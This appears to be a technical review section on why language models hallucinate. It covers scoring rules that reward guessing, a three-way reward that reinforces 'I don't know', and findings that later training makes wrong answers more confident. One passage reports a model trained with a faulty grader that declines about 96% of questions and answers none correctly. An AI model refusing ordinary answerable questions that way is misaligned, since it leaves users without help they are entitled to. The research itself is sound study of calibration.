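In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that common ways of training and testing models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose a model's best guess at Benedict's county has a 10% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, guessing scores 0.1 on average. Under this scoring, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

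Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs a point. The same guess now earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so declining is better. If p is the chance of being right and a is the score for declining, the model should answer only when

p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a) / 2

With a at zero, the model should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Even if a developer removes every unknown fact from the target responses in the SFT data, they could later bring the guessing back by rewarding accuracy alone or by choosing the model version with the highest accuracy on a benchmark.

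### Rewarding "I don't know"

Wei and colleagues built this scoring into reinforcement learning. A correct answer gets +1, "I don't know" gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −1. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and training uses

signal = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers the Benedict question eight times, naming the wrong state five times and admitting ignorance three times. The average reward is −0.625, so the admissions get a positive signal and the wrong answers a negative one. Under a two-way reward, where every response except a correct answer gets −1, all eight responses score the same and the model learns nothing from them. If the group also contains correct answers, an admission still gets a positive signal as long as wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which matches the 50% threshold.

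The table shows results, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG without retrieval. For the third row, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if all were wrong.

| Further training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| SFT on correct answers | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
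| Reinforcement learning, two-way reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

The three-way reward reduced wrong answers by 28 points and correct ones by only 1.4, a much better tradeoff than relabelling achieved. The SFT rows probably make SFT look worse than it should. Training on bare answers seems to have stopped the model from reasoning first, since its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, fell from 83.0% to 16.3%.

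Changing the reward for declining moved the threshold roughly as the formula predicts. In runs with retrieval, the share of wrong answers was 26.9% with a reward of −0.5, 19.4% with 0 and 15.8% with +0.5. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 also lowered the share of correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5%.

When Wei and colleagues also gave a reward of +1 for declining questions they had labelled unknown to the model, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They suggest the labels were out of date because what the model knows changes during training. Reinforcement learning samples new answers throughout training, so those answers reflect what the model knows at the time.

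The method needs a good grader. With a simple rule-based grader instead of a language model, the trained model declined about 96% of questions and got none right. A grader that rejects correct answers over their wording would have this effect, because declining then becomes the safest response to every question. The method also relies on questions with one short answer, since none of the three rewards fits a biography with twelve true claims and three false ones.

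### More confident mistakes

Later training can also make the remaining errors harder to detect. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 short factual questions to Tülu 3 8B and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Confident and correct (% of questions) | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Confident answers that were wrong (%) |
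|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49 | 0.28 | 4 |
| SFT | 13.25 | 1.16 | 8 |
| Preference training | 21.29 | 2.79 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.62 | 3.83 | 13 |

The model also became more confident in its right answers, but a high probability became a weaker sign that an answer was right. The size of the first step is uncertain because Huang and colleagues' tables give three different counts of the base model's confident errors (23, 38 and 63).

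These results are compatible with the improvement in OLMo, because a model could decline more requests for biographies and still be more confident in its wrong answers. The questions required only a name, which left little room to decline, so the results show how confident a model is when it does answer.

Other training stages affect how a curator should test for knowledge. About two-thirds of the confident errors in finished models stayed the same across repeated samples. A measure of disagreement between samples ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a right one 78% of the time for base models, but only 51% of the time for finished models, which is about chance. Tests that rely on disagreement, such as NOVA's, should therefore use the base model rather than the finished assistant.

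Huang and colleagues also tried limiting how far preference training can push two responses apart. The limit mainly helps when training runs too long. With Mistral 7B, it reduced confident errors from 2,409 to 1,559 after eight epochs, but only from 1,630 to 1,591 after one.

### Do the gains from clean SFT data last?

Becker and colleagues did not test whether Recall Rewrite's gains add to those from preference training or reinforcement learning, and they call the question open. Wei and colleagues started from finished assistants, so we can't tell from their results whether cleaner SFT data would have helped. FLAME kept its advantage after preference training, but that training was much smaller in scale than the reinforcement learning that labs now use.

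Reinforcement learning could make the SFT data matter less. If the training includes enough factual questions and penalises wrong answers, it may remove a model's habit of guessing, whatever its cause. The gain might not carry over to long answers or to subjects outside the training questions.

The SFT data could also determine how well reinforcement learning works, because a model can only be rewarded for responses it produces. Suppose that after SFT, a model says "I don't know" only once in 1,000 attempts. A group of eight responses would then include an "I don't know" less than 1% of the time, so training would rarely have one to reinforce. Adding a few well-placed "I don't know" responses to the SFT data might fix this, even if the other responses still contained unknown facts.

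For a direct test, researchers would train two copies of a base model, one on the original responses and one on cleaned ones, and then give both the same preference training and reinforcement learning. A third copy, trained on the original responses plus a few refusals, would show whether the cleaning was necessary. They would need to count true claims, false claims and refusals after every stage, since a single score might not show a difference in how often the models decline to answer.
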